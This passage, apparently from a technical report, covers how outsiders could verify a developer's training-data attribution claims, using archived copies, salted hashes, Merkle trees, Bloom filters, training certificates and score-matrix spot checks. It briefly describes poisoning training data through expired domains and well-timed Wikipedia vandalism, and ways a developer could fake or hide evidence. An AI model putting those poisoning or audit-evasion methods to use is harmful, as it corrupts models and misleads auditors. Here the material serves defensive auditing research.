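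Anyone who follows the first three steps will get the same result, but honest attempts can go wrong at the fourth and fifth. Text extraction programs differ in what they treat as the main content of a page, and one that drops tables might remove every sum from the worksheet. The reader would then have the right page and a matching digest, but a text with no percentages. The developer can prevent this by naming its extraction program and settings, or by publishing the extracted text next to the record.

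Deduplication causes a different kind of mismatch. Developers usually remove repeated text before training, and this can remove a large share of a corpus. When Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the first copy of each sentence in their sample of Common Corpus, the number of sentences fell from about 341 million to 163 million, largely because patents and government filings repeat the same standard wording. They report that the corpus's creators had described its duplicates as negligible. The developer's identifier for a repeated sentence points to the copy that was kept, but someone searching for the text could easily find another copy and conclude that the developer had given the wrong source. Removing sentences also leaves gaps, so the document that the model saw may not match any page in full.

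Some documents have no public address, such as those from licensed newspaper archives, scanned books or customers' data. For a book, the developer can give the title, edition and page, which is enough to check a quotation from Clarke's novel. For an unpublished document, the developer can give only an internal number. Readers can still use this number to see when the same document appears under several queries, and an auditor with access to the corpus could use it to look up the document.

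### How quickly links decay

A plain URL is the easiest identifier to publish and the least durable. The best measurements of URL durability come from image datasets that share links instead of copies. *LAION-5B* (2022), for example, describes a collection of 5.8 billion image URLs with their captions.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) checked the links in one such dataset, Conceptual Captions. Of the 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. If web pages changed at the same rate, a list of the top ten retrieved documents published only as links would have about nine working links after five years, and about three would lead to the original page.

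Many of the changes were probably harmless, since resizing an image alters the file. Web pages could change even more often, because a new advert or date changes the code but not the article. Comparing exact copies therefore overstates how much evidence is lost, and checking only whether a link still works understates it.

Carlini and colleagues also checked LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million images, by visual similarity instead of exact comparison. Five months after the dataset's release, about 175 million images (43%) no longer closely matched the originals. Four months later the number had risen only to 183 million. Steady decay would have produced a larger increase, so part of the early jump may come from differences in how the two teams downloaded and processed the images.

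Links in academic writing seem to last longer, although the estimates vary. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* found that about half of the URLs in a digital library journal had stopped working ten years after publication. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) found problems with only about 15% of the links to data and methods in papers from 2011, and under 5% of those in papers from 2021. That study tested whether the server returned a page, so a page with different content would have passed.

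Link decay also weakens claims that a document was in the training data. In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023), researchers wanted images that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had definitely trained on. They knew which LAION links its developers had used, but about 10% of the links they tried were dead. They couldn't rule out that some of the working links had been dead, or had led to different images, when the developers downloaded the data. Publishing a complete list of URLs would leave the same uncertainty unless the developer had also recorded what it received from each one.

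Social media posts have the same weakness. Marone and Van Durme note that distributing tweets is restricted, and researchers often share their identifiers instead. Once the author deletes a tweet, its identifier can no longer be used to retrieve it.

When an item in a dataset becomes unavailable, a replacement is fine for training a model but useless to someone checking whether a particular worksheet contained a particular sum. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader that needed 100,000 working images from a list of web addresses and moved on to a new address whenever one failed. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that stores its own copies and replaces any image that must be removed with a similar one.

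### Changed pages as a means of deception

A link can also lead to something planted on purpose. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and decide what visitors see. Carlini and colleagues found expired domains in all ten of the datasets they studied. These domains hosted 0.29% of the images in the English part of LAION-5B and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 set of photographs of public figures. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M. The researchers were worried that people might plant harmful training data this way, but found no sign that anyone had.

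Someone could also use an expired domain to fake or discredit an attribution finding. A developer that had invented a document could buy an expired domain and put the text there for readers to find. Somebody who wanted to discredit a genuine finding could buy the domain of a quoted page and replace the text, and the page's current owner could do the same without buying anything. Content hashes published with the finding would reveal later changes to the page, but would not expose a developer that had planted the text beforehand. A Common Crawl record from before training is much better protection against that, because the developer would have needed to plant the text before the crawl.

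Archived copies can mislead readers too. English Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month, and collecting them takes nearly a day. If someone vandalises an article just before it is collected, the false text stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a well-timed attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in this way, ignoring practical obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit. If a developer trains a model on the snapshot and quotes the false text as evidence, a reader who checks the live article would not find it and might accuse the developer of making it up. If the developer gives the snapshot date and the revision number as well as the title, the reader can find the vandalised version in the article's edit history.

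## Content hashes and commitments to the corpus

A developer can protect its quotations against later tampering by publishing a content hash of each retrieved document. A content hash is a short string that a fixed, public procedure computes from a text, so anyone who runs the procedure on the same text gets the same result. The most widely used procedure, SHA-256, returns 32 bytes for a text of any length. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and adding a line break after the word, which most readers would never notice, changes the beginning to 5891b5b5.

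SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same one. The only known way to recover an unknown text from its hash is to guess texts and hash them. If the developer in the invented study publishes the hash of its school worksheet in January and the worksheet itself in June, a reader can hash the June version and check that it is the one the developer had in January.

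### When the same document gives a different hash

One extra space changes the whole hash, so a reader with a genuine copy of the worksheet can easily get a mismatch. For example, the reader's copy may have curly quotation marks where the developer's has straight ones. The developer therefore has to publish every clean-up step it applied to the text before hashing (its normalisation). A short program with a few sample texts and their hashes would be enough.

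Heavy normalisation makes matches easier to find, but it also makes it easier to hide edits. A rule that deleted all digits would give the same hash to a worksheet that calculates 20% of 60 and an otherwise identical one that calculates 15% of 80. Removing spaces can also lose information, since Python uses them to group lines of code. A developer can publish two hashes per document, one of the exact text it scored and one of a normalised version for people looking for their own work.

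Normalisation doesn't help with near-duplicates. A newspaper that hashes its own article will find no match if the developer's copy has a "Read more" link in the middle or lacks the last paragraph. It will also find none if the developer split the article into 512-token pieces before hashing, unless the newspaper splits it in the same places. So a match is strong evidence that the text is on the developer's list, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it isn't. Developers already compute MinHash fingerprints, which are similar for similar texts. Marone and Van Durme note that the makers of GPT-3 and other models used MinHash to remove duplicates from their training data but did not release the fingerprints.

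### Guessing attacks and salts

Anyone who holds a text can hash it and look for the result in a published list. A rights holder such as a publisher could check its whole archive against the hashes of 5 million documents, which take up only 160 megabytes, without the developer's permission. Few developers with a private corpus are likely to publish such a list, because they would in effect be showing every publisher which of its works they had copied.

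Someone who knows only part of a text may also be able to recover the rest from the list of hashes. Suppose the corpus contains a hospital letter written from a standard template, and an attacker knows everything in it except the patient's nine-digit number. An ordinary computer could hash all billion possible letters within an hour or so, and the one whose hash is on the list would reveal the number. This is one reason lawyers disagree about whether a hash of personal data is itself personal data.

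The standard defence is a salt, a long random number that the developer adds to the text before hashing. The resulting hash is a commitment. It hides the text, because an attacker would also have to guess the salt, and it binds the developer, who can't later produce a different text and salt with the same hash. To reveal a document, the developer publishes the text with its salt, and readers can recompute the hash. Each document needs its own salt, because publishing a shared one with the first document would expose the rest of the list to guessing.

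In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) commit to a model's parameters with a salted SHA-256 hash. They first round every parameter to eight decimal places, because computers can differ slightly in their arithmetic and any difference would change the hash.

Salting the hashes also prevents publishers from checking the list for their own articles. A newspaper testing its own article and an attacker testing a guess perform the same check, so any published list that allows one allows the other. With salted hashes, the developer decides whose questions to answer.

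### Building a Merkle tree

A developer can commit to the whole pool with a single hash by building a Merkle tree, which combines the documents' hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

A toy two-digit hash can show this by hand. Suppose the pool contains four documents with salted hashes of 63 for the school worksheet, 81 for the tip calculator, 17 for the tax leaflet and 42 for the bread recipe. The combined hash of any two is the last two digits of 3 times the left hash plus 7 times the right hash.

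1. Worksheet and tip calculator: 3 × 63 + 7 × 81 = 756, which gives 56.
2. Tax leaflet and bread recipe: 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345, which gives 45.
3. Root: 3 × 56 + 7 × 45 = 483, which gives 83.

The developer publishes the root, 83. When it later quotes the worksheet, it releases the text, the salt and an inclusion proof, which consists of the two hashes the reader lacks (81 and 45) and their positions. The reader hashes the text with the salt to get 63, combines it with 81 to get 56, and combines that with 45 to get 83, which matches the published root. The reader learns nothing about the other three documents except the hashes 81 and 45.

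If the developer had edited the worksheet after publishing the root, its hash would be different, say 30. The reader would then get 57 and finally 86, which doesn't match the published root. With a two-digit hash, the developer could keep rewording the worksheet until the result matched, which would take about a hundred attempts. A real tree uses SHA-256 at every step, which makes that search infeasible.

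Salts matter here as well, because an inclusion proof always contains the hash of the neighbouring document. Without a salt, anyone who received the proof for the worksheet could test guesses about the tip calculator's contents against its hash.

Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a tree with 22 levels has room for 4,194,304 documents and one with 23 has room for 8,388,608. A pool of 5 million documents therefore needs 23 levels, and an inclusion proof contains 23 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 736 bytes. For the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues scored, a proof would contain 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

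When a level has an odd number of hashes, Xu and colleagues repeat the last one to complete the pair. Under this rule, a list of three documents and the same list with the third document repeated have the same root, so a developer should publish the number of documents next to the root.

### What a published root proves

A developer can publish a root before its study begins, preferably before it chooses its queries, in a place where it can't change the date. Each inclusion proof then shows that the quoted document was in the committed set on that date and has not changed since.

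A commitment to the corpus only partly supports a claim about which documents the model was trained on. The developer could have committed to the files it had before deduplication, which would include documents the model never saw. It could also have added reputable reference works it never trained on, or left out a hundred thousand pirated novels. The root would look equally valid in each case. An inclusion proof shows that a document is in the committed set, but an ordinary Merkle tree provides no comparable proof that a document is absent.

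Xu and colleagues build their dataset root from the documents' identifiers, without the texts. A developer who copied that design could rewrite the worksheet, keep its identifier and still have a matching root.

With a root for the whole corpus, a developer could also let outsiders confirm that the pool was a random sample of the committed documents without reading any of them. It would publish the root and the number of documents, then wait for a random number it doesn't control, such as a public lottery result, and use it to pick the positions of the documents to score. Inclusion proofs for 5 million documents, in a corpus as large as the one Chang and colleagues used, would take up about 4.6 gigabytes.

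### Data Portraits

A Data Portrait lets people look up short passages, which avoids some of the problems with whole-document hashes. Marone and Van Durme built a 27-gigabyte portrait of the Pile, a public corpus of about 825 gigabytes that developers have used to train many open models.

The underlying structure is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To record a string, a program computes several hashes of it and sets the bits at the corresponding positions to one. To look up a string, the program checks the bits at the positions given by the same hashes. If any of them is zero, the string was never recorded. If all of them are one, it probably was, although other strings may have set those bits. Marone and Van Durme designed their filter for a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and measured 7 in 10,000 on newspaper text written after the Pile came out. They could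 have lowered the design rate to 1 in 10,000 with a filter of about 36 gigabytes.

They cut each document into consecutive, non-overlapping strings of 50 characters and recorded them. They chose 50 because only about 1.6% of such strings in a large part of the Pile occurred there more than once, compared with 79% of 10-character strings. A search tests every 50-character window of the user's passage, so it finds the stored strings wherever the cuts fell. Any passage of at least 99 characters from the corpus must contain one complete stored string.

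A single match is weak evidence, because a 200-character passage has 151 windows and about one search in seven would produce a false match somewhere. But a passage of that length that is in the corpus will produce at least three matches, exactly 50 characters apart. If false matches fall at random, three of them would have this spacing in about 1 search in 20 million. Marone and Van Durme tried the method on paragraphs from the Pile and from *New York Times* articles published in August 2023, and it classified all of them correctly in about 15 milliseconds each. The test was small, covering roughly 5,500 words.

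The lookup returns only yes or no, so a user can't see where a passage came from, how often it occurs or what surrounds it. When one word of a passage has changed, the text on either side will still match if it is long enough. The lookup therefore works much better than whole-document hashing for the newspaper with the "Read more" link. Marone and Van Durme also normalise spaces so that code matches at any indentation.

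Leaving out the overlapping strings protects the text as well as saving space. If the filter contained every window, someone who knew one passage could try each possible next character until one matched, and continue through the document this way. With separate strings, they have to guess 50 characters at once. The false positives also help, because an attacker who tried all billion possible numbers in the hospital letter would get about a million false matches along with the true one. With an unsalted SHA-256 hash, only the true number would match.

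If a developer with a private corpus released a filter like this, readers could check it for some kinds of dishonesty. A filter with almost every bit set to one would match any text, but anyone could detect this by testing whether newly written paragraphs match. Omissions are harder to find, and the best evidence of one would be the model reproducing a long passage from a known work that the filter doesn't match.

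### Tying the commitment to the training run

A commitment binds a developer to a set of files, but readers still have to trust that those files produced the model. Xu and colleagues partly address this with a training ledger, which records the documents the model saw and a commitment to the new parameters after each training step or at chosen checkpoints. Each entry also contributes to a running hash, so changing an old entry would alter every later hash. A developer could still write a consistent ledger for a run that never took place, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger does not prove the training happened as recorded.

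Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a proof-of-training-data protocol in 2023. A model predicts a document unusually well for a while after training on it, so a verifier with snapshots of the model can check whether the declared documents left this trace at the right times. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that the declared documents would leave the same trace if the developer had also secretly trained on others. In their experiments, the protocol could not reliably detect added data.

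Repeating parts of the training is a more direct check. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol for companies that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model. The contractor first commits to snapshots of the run using Merkle trees, and a random draw then decides which stretches a committee will repeat. Different chips round numbers differently, so even an honest repeat never matches exactly. Su and colleagues therefore measured how much gradients differ between honest runs, and the protocol rejects anything beyond that range. In their tests on Qwen3, a family of open language models, the checks increased computation by 14.3%. The committee needs the training data to repeat the steps, and Su and colleagues say that the protocol does not keep data private during disputes. A developer with a private corpus would therefore need auditors it trusts.

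#### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma have the developer repeat training steps on its own machines. At every training step, their software adds a signed record to a chain. The record includes hashes of the batch of text, a fingerprint of the parameters before and after the step, and a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages used to set the size of updates). The software repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random after it has recorded each step's results, and checks that the results match.

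They tested this on models of 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. In their main configurations, which split the work between graphics processors, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In their experiments, they almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that other researchers have found sufficient to poison a model.

Small amounts of undeclared data are harder to detect. If each step has a 1% chance of being repeated, a developer that falsifies 500 steps will escape every check less than 1% of the time, but one that falsifies 100 steps will escape 37% of the time, and one that adds a single undeclared batch will escape 99% of the time. The certificate is therefore good evidence that a developer didn't train on a large undeclared collection, but poor evidence that it never trained on a particular book.

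A developer with a private corpus faces three other difficulties. The verifier needs the model's final parameters, which many developers keep secret. The verifier must also trust a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the developer's computers and holds the signing keys. Finally, Liu and Sharma call it an engineering assumption that a developer can't forge the program's behaviour, and they suggest a slower cryptographic replacement.

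The third difficulty is that the certificate may reveal the text. It contains a hash for every overlapping window of tokens, so that a verifier can look up any passage, and the formula for these hashes is simple enough to reverse. For example, with windows of three tokens and a base of 10, a document that begins with the tokens 4, 7, 2 and 9 has 472 and 729 as its first two hashes. Someone who knows the first three tokens can remove the 4 from 472 to get 72, multiply by 10 to get 720, and subtract this from 729 to get the fourth token, 9. The fifth follows in the same way. A real system uses much larger numbers and keeps only remainders after division by a large prime, but the arithmetic still works. Liu and Sharma describe their certificate as privacy-preserving, but with the formula they give, anyone who had one passage and the ordered hashes could work out the text that follows. Their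 website also stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, and publishing only the filter would be safer.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that convinces a reader that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs in a system called ZkAudit. The developer publishes commitments to the training data, uses public randomness to fix the order in which the model trains on the data, and produces a proof for each training step. It then publishes a commitment to the finished parameters. An outsider can request any calculation on the data and the model, and the developer returns the result with another proof.

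This approach comes closest to what a reader of an attribution study would want, because the calculation could in principle be the influence scores themselves. The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. ZkAudit took between 47.5 and 328 seconds to prove one training step on a single image for MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. In one demonstration, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved that none of 1,020 training images closely resembled a rights holder's image, for $108. They didn't try a language model. Even if proving one document's gradient took only 47.5 seconds, proving the gradients for 5 million documents would take one machine seven and a half years, and gradients in a model with billions of parameters would take far longer to prove.

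Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim much better figures for language models, at 17 to 31 seconds per step on sequences of 2,048 tokens. They achieve this by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which adds a few small matrices to a finished model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The proofs therefore don't cover the pretraining data, which is what attribution studies examine.

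Sharma's master's thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), combines a proof of training with a check on whose data was used. A bank that suspects a company of training on stolen customer records can commit to those records, and an auditor can learn whether they overlap with the company's training data without seeing either dataset. The protocol works for linear and logistic regression, at about 3 seconds per step. It relies on two separate commitments to the training data, and Sharma has not yet found a way to prove that both cover the same data, so a company could train on one dataset and submit another for the comparison.

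| Method | Largest model tried | Reported cost | What stays on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ledger (Xu and colleagues) | Small logistic regression | Not measured | That the recorded steps happened |
| Replay by committee (Su and colleagues) | Qwen3, fine-tuning only | 14.3% more computation | That most of the committee is honest and keeps the data confidential |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 1.19× time and 1.11× memory | The scrambled program, and small amounts of undeclared data |
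| ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | MobileNet v2 | 47.5–328 seconds per image and step | That the committed data are what they appear to be |
| Proof with overlap check (Sharma) | Regression with 23 features | About 3 seconds per step | That both commitments contain the same data |

The 52-billion-parameter model in Anthropic's study is about 26 times the size of the largest model in the table. The developer also has to set up each of these methods before training starts, so none of them can certify the models that Anthropic and Cohere have already studied.

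### Why testing the weights is a weak substitute

For an existing model, an outsider might try membership inference, which tests the model itself for signs that it trained on a text. The usual sign is that the model predicts the text better than expected, but it is hard to know how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that convincing evidence requires a known false positive rate, the chance that the test would flag a model that was not trained on the text. Measuring this rate would involve retraining the model many times without the text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computation if they did.

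As a shortcut, some researchers run the test on documents published after training ended, which the model can't have seen. But newer documents differ from older ones in other ways, so a test that separates pre-2017 Wikipedia articles from those written after 2023 may only be detecting dates and recent events. Others compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. This fails because other sites quote and summarise popular articles once they are published, and a model trained on those sites may predict an article well without having seen it.

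The tests are also easy to defeat on purpose. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that other language models had paraphrased, then ran nine membership tests using the original wording. The tests did much worse than they did on a model trained on the originals. They are even weaker for pretraining data, because a model typically sees each pretraining document only once. Paraphrasing would also defeat a hash lookup, because the developer could honestly commit to the reworded version and the original writer would find no match.

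Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence from a model's behaviour. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. A publisher can also put a random nine-digit number in each article and, after the model is trained, rank all billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them in that position. If the true number comes in the top ten, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in 100 million, and the test requires no retraining. If a retrieved document contained such a number, its publisher could confirm the developer's claim that the model trained on the document. But developers pick retrieved documents after training, from whatever the corpus contains, and hardly any web pages contain numbers like these.

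## The full distribution of influence scores

Hashes and commitments can establish which documents a developer scored, but readers also need evidence about the scores, and a list of ten retrieved documents provides very little. Some of Ruis and colleagues' main conclusions depend on all 5 million scores for each query. Nobody can check these conclusions by reading documents, but an outsider could check them from the score matrix alone, even if the developer removed every document name and shuffled the rows.

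### Findings that depend on every score

The best quantitative evidence that Cohere's models learned procedures is a set of correlations. If a document that helps with one slope question helps about as much with another, it probably teaches something that both questions need. Ruis and colleagues measured this with Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the scores in two queries' columns, x̄ and ȳ are the column averages, and each sum runs over all documents. The result is 1 when the two columns rise and fall exactly together, and close to 0 when they have no linear relationship.

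Suppose the developer in the invented study adds the query "What is 30% of 50?". The school worksheet scores 0.05, the tip calculator 0.06, the bread recipe 0.01 and everything else 0. These scores have a correlation of 0.94 with the scores for "What is 15% of 80?". The correlation between the 15% query and the capital query is −0.29, because no document helps with both. A reader can calculate these correlations without knowing which row is the worksheet, as long as the developer shuffles whole rows and not each column separately.

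Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation for every pair of their 80 main queries and released the results, along with those for the control questions. For the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual ones. One control question, which states that a line's slope is −22 and then asks for the slope, had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions. As a stricter test, the team counted the pairs of same-type questions whose correlation was higher than any between a question of that type and a query of another type. For the larger model, 138 of 190 pairs of slope questions passed. Only 34 pairs of linear equation questions did, and the team attributed most of the correlation between those questions to superficial similarity.

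The sizes of these correlations matter much more than their p-values. With 5 million documents, a correlation of about 0.001 is enough for a p-value of 0.004 if the documents are independent. Ruis and colleagues describe p-values of about that size as showing a significant absence of correlation, but a p-value can't show that.

Layout also affects the correlations. Two of the larger model's slope answers with the same wording but different numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two of the smaller model's answers that both came to −22 but had different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. Among the smaller model's factual questions, the highest correlation (0.63) was between the questions about the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva, probably because both answers were short and ended in a quoted word.

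Readers can't tell from the published correlations what produces them. A high correlation could come from a few hundred documents that score very highly on both queries, or from millions that follow the same faint pattern. With the full matrix of scores, readers could delete the highest-scoring rows and recalculate the correlation. They could also subtract each document's average score on the control questions and see how much of the correlation remains.

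The claim that the models rely less on individual documents when they reason is about the size of the scores. To check it, a reader would take these steps for each query:

1. Divide the scores by the information content of the completion, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The unit is the nat, and a long or surprising completion has more of them.
2. Keep the positive scores and sort them from highest to lowest.
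3. Add up the top 1%, the top 5%, the top 20% and so on.

For the capital query in the invented study, the positive scores are 0.09, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01, so the top half contributes 0.16 of the 0.20 total before dividing by nats. In Cohere's results, most factual questions had higher totals than mathematical questions at every point in the ranking.

These totals assume that each document acts independently, but near-duplicates don't. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this kind of addition by retraining a 50-million-parameter model on different subsets of a corpus and ranking the subsets by how well the resulting models performed. Adding up the paper's own relevance scores predicted the ranking poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.086. Allowing for overlap between documents raised it to 0.360. Those scores come from a method that needs much less compute than Cohere's, so the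 figures may not carry over. But a reader shouldn't take a total of 0.20 as a forecast of what deleting the documents would do.

Ruis and colleagues also measured how concentrated the influence is at the top of each ranking by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the rank for the top 500 documents. The slope shows how quickly scores fall. For example, the capital query's scores drop from 0.09 at rank 1 to 0.07 at rank 2, which gives a slope of ln(0.07/0.09) / ln 2 = −0.36. This is also the average slope for the mathematical questions that the larger model got right, while the average for the factual questions it got right was −0.32. The 500th document has about a ninth of the top document's score at a slope of −0.36, and about a seventh at −0.32.

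This difference is small, and the team suspects noise could explain it. The steepest slope (−0.45) is for a question about a line through two points, and the top document for that question is a web page about a 1946 lunar eclipse seen from a Pacific island. A reader given a score matrix that doesn't identify the documents could reproduce the slope exactly but couldn't tell that the top document is about an eclipse.

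Two other results need a little more than one nameless matrix:

- **The two models compared.** For the 36 prompts that both models answered, the average correlation between their scores was 0.02, and the highest was 0.19. Ruis and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model relies on very different documents. Errors specific to each model's scores would also lower the correlation, so the result is only suggestive. To let outsiders reproduce it, the developer must list the documents in the same order in both matrices.
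- **Sources.** Documents from StackExchange appeared among the top 50 for mathematical questions 50 times as often as in the training data for the smaller model, and 62 times as often for the larger one. The team made the same comparison down to the top 500,000. An outsider would need a label for each row, such as "code" or "Wikipedia", which adds 5 megabytes at one byte per document.

### Raw and normalised scores

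Ruis and colleagues used their scores in more than one form, and each form can change different conclusions. Dividing a column by the completion's nats affects comparisons between queries, but not the ranking within each column, the correlations or the slopes. For example, if a completion of 20 nats has a top score of 0.4 and a completion of 2 nats has a top score of 0.1, the first top document has four times the raw influence of the second but less influence per nat (0.02 against 0.05).

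Dividing each row by the size of the document's gradient changes all of these. If the worksheet has a gradient of size 3 and the tip calculator one of size 2, their scores for "What is 15% of 80?" become 0.02 and 0.025, and the tip calculator moves to the top. The adjustment is meant to lower the rank of documents like the eclipse page, which may rank highly only because their gradients are large. But Ruis and colleagues say it is unclear whether such documents are noise or influence the answer. A developer that published only the adjusted scores would be deciding that question for the reader.

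Differences in document length can affect influence scores. Some methods average the loss over a document's tokens and others sum it, so a 1,000-token document could score a thousand times higher with a sum than with an average. Cohere's documents were all 512 tokens long, so differences in length did not affect its scores.

A developer can cover these cases by publishing the raw scores, the nats for each query (80 numbers), and the length and gradient size of each document (40 megabytes). Readers can then do the division themselves, so the developer doesn't need to publish several matrices.

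### Size and cheaper formats

For 80 queries and 5 million documents, the matrix contains 400 million scores, which take up 1.6 gigabytes per model at 32 bits each. Size is therefore not a good reason to keep Cohere's scores private. Size would be a better reason for Google's study of C4, where 5,400 prompts and 365 million passages would produce about 2 trillion scores, or 7.9 terabytes.

There are several smaller alternatives, and the table shows what readers could recalculate from each for Cohere's 80 queries.

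| Release | Size per model | Correlations | Total influence | Slope of the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 1.6 GB | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random sample of 50,000 rows | 16 MB | Closely | Closely | No |
| Top 10,000 scores per query, with row numbers | 6.4 MB | No | Only for those documents | Yes |
| Histogram with 1,000 bars per query | 0.3 MB | No | Approximately | Approximately |
| Correlations only | 26 KB | Already calculated | No | No |

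A histogram counts how many documents scored within each range. It doesn't show which scores on different queries belong to the same document, so readers can't use it to calculate correlations between queries. Their estimates of total influence would also be poor unless the bars near zero were very narrow, because most of the 5 million scores lie there.

Lists of the top 10,000 scores keep the row numbers, but a document on one query's list will often be missing from another's. Using only the documents on both lists would distort the correlation, because those documents all score highly for both queries.

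A random sample of whole rows preserves the correlations well. With 50,000 rows, the sampling error is usually below 0.01, though it is larger if a few documents dominate. But the sample would contain only about five of the top 500 documents for any query, far too few to estimate a slope. If a developer published the sample and the top 10,000 scores, readers could check nearly everything in the table using about 22 megabytes of data per model.

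### A study that released its scores

For *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published their attribution scores and the small matrices they had fine-tuned on Hugging Face, and their code, documents and queries on GitHub. They had made up the facts and generated the documents themselves, so they had no corpus to protect. One set, for example, describes fictitious functions that always return the same value. When they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the documents, they knew exactly which ones could have taught it each fact.

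In the main experiments, the team scored pools of 50 to 5,000 documents against 200 queries, so the largest matrix for any one method contains a million scores and takes up 4 megabytes. Computing the scores for all the methods took about 2,400 GPU hours, and other researchers can now avoid repeating that computation.

The team's main finding comes from comparing whole distributions of influence scores. In one experiment, 50 documents taught each fact, and the pool of 5,000 documents also contained decoys that copied the wording of the queries. A simple method that compares gradients put only 1% of the right documents in its top 50, no better than chance. When the team plotted all the scores, those of the right documents overlapped almost completely with the rest.

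Yu and colleagues traced much of the overlap to the loss function. The usual gradient for each token contains a factor of (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the key word with probability 0.99, that word contributes only a hundredth of what it would without the factor. Averaging over the document's tokens then dilutes its contribution further. Removing the factor raised the share of correct documents in the top 50 to 35%. Removing it and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share to 100%, and the two sets of scores no longer overlapped.

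A reader given only the original top 50 would have concluded that the method had found nothing, but the plots show that the signal was present and diluted. In one extreme case, removing the factor moved a relevant document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. A developer that releases scores should also explain which loss it used and how it combined the tokens, since these choices can greatly change a document's rank even when the model is the same.

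The experiment is an easy case, with one-word answers and facts that appear nowhere else. But the change of loss also helped on an existing benchmark, where the team deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained. With EK-FAC, the method behind Cohere's scores, accuracy fell by 46% with both changes and by 30% without them. For a private corpus, nobody can mark the relevant documents on such a plot, so readers would see only the shape of the distribution.

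### Spot checks

A developer could make up a score matrix that has the right correlations. To guard against this, an auditor can pick rows at random, ask the developer for the documents behind them, then recalculate the scores and compare them with the published ones. Before the audit, the developer must fix the matrix and tie each row to a document, using the kind of commitment described in the previous section. Otherwise it could correct the rows after learning which ones the auditor picked.

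Checking 300 documents is enough to detect widespread errors. If 1% of the rows are false, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true row, and the chance that all 300 do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false row.

Random checks are unlikely to catch false rows when there are only a few, even if those rows are important. A developer could fill the top 500 for a query by falsifying only 500 of the 5 million rows. Checking 300 random documents would then have a 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%, chance of catching any of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 30,000 documents.

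The top of each ranking therefore needs its own check. If a tenth of one query's top 500 documents are false, a random sample of 30 from those 500 will include at least one false one about 96% of the time. For 80 queries, this requires checking 2,400 documents, in addition to the 300 from the whole matrix.

Neither check is likely to catch the fraud that would matter most for Cohere's conclusion, which depends on certain documents *not* ranking highly. A developer could give a low score to every document that contains an answer, like the tax leaflet in the invented study, so that these rows lie among the other 5 million. An auditor could look for documents that score highly on most questions of a type but strangely low on one. The developer could avoid this by lowering every score in the document's row, so the auditor would do better to search the pool's text for the answers and rescore the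 documents that contain them.

Recalculated scores won't match exactly even if the developer is honest, so small differences in rank are not evidence of fraud, and the auditor should settle on a tolerance before starting. On a 124-million-parameter model, Ruis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between scores calculated with their shortcuts and those from a fuller calculation. Their code and a public implementation agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.993 and an average of 46.7 of the top 50 documents in common.

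The auditor should also use independent code where possible. Yu and colleagues found that padding tokens, which programs add to make texts the same length, could dominate the gradients in their model and reduce one method's accuracy to chance. If the developer's program had the same fault, an auditor who ran it would get the same wrong scores and approve them.

### Matching a document to its row

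In a short ethics statement, Min and colleagues warn that "high-resolution attribution tables" can expose sensitive text or help people reconstruct which documents were in the corpus. They don't test this, but it follows from how influence scores work.

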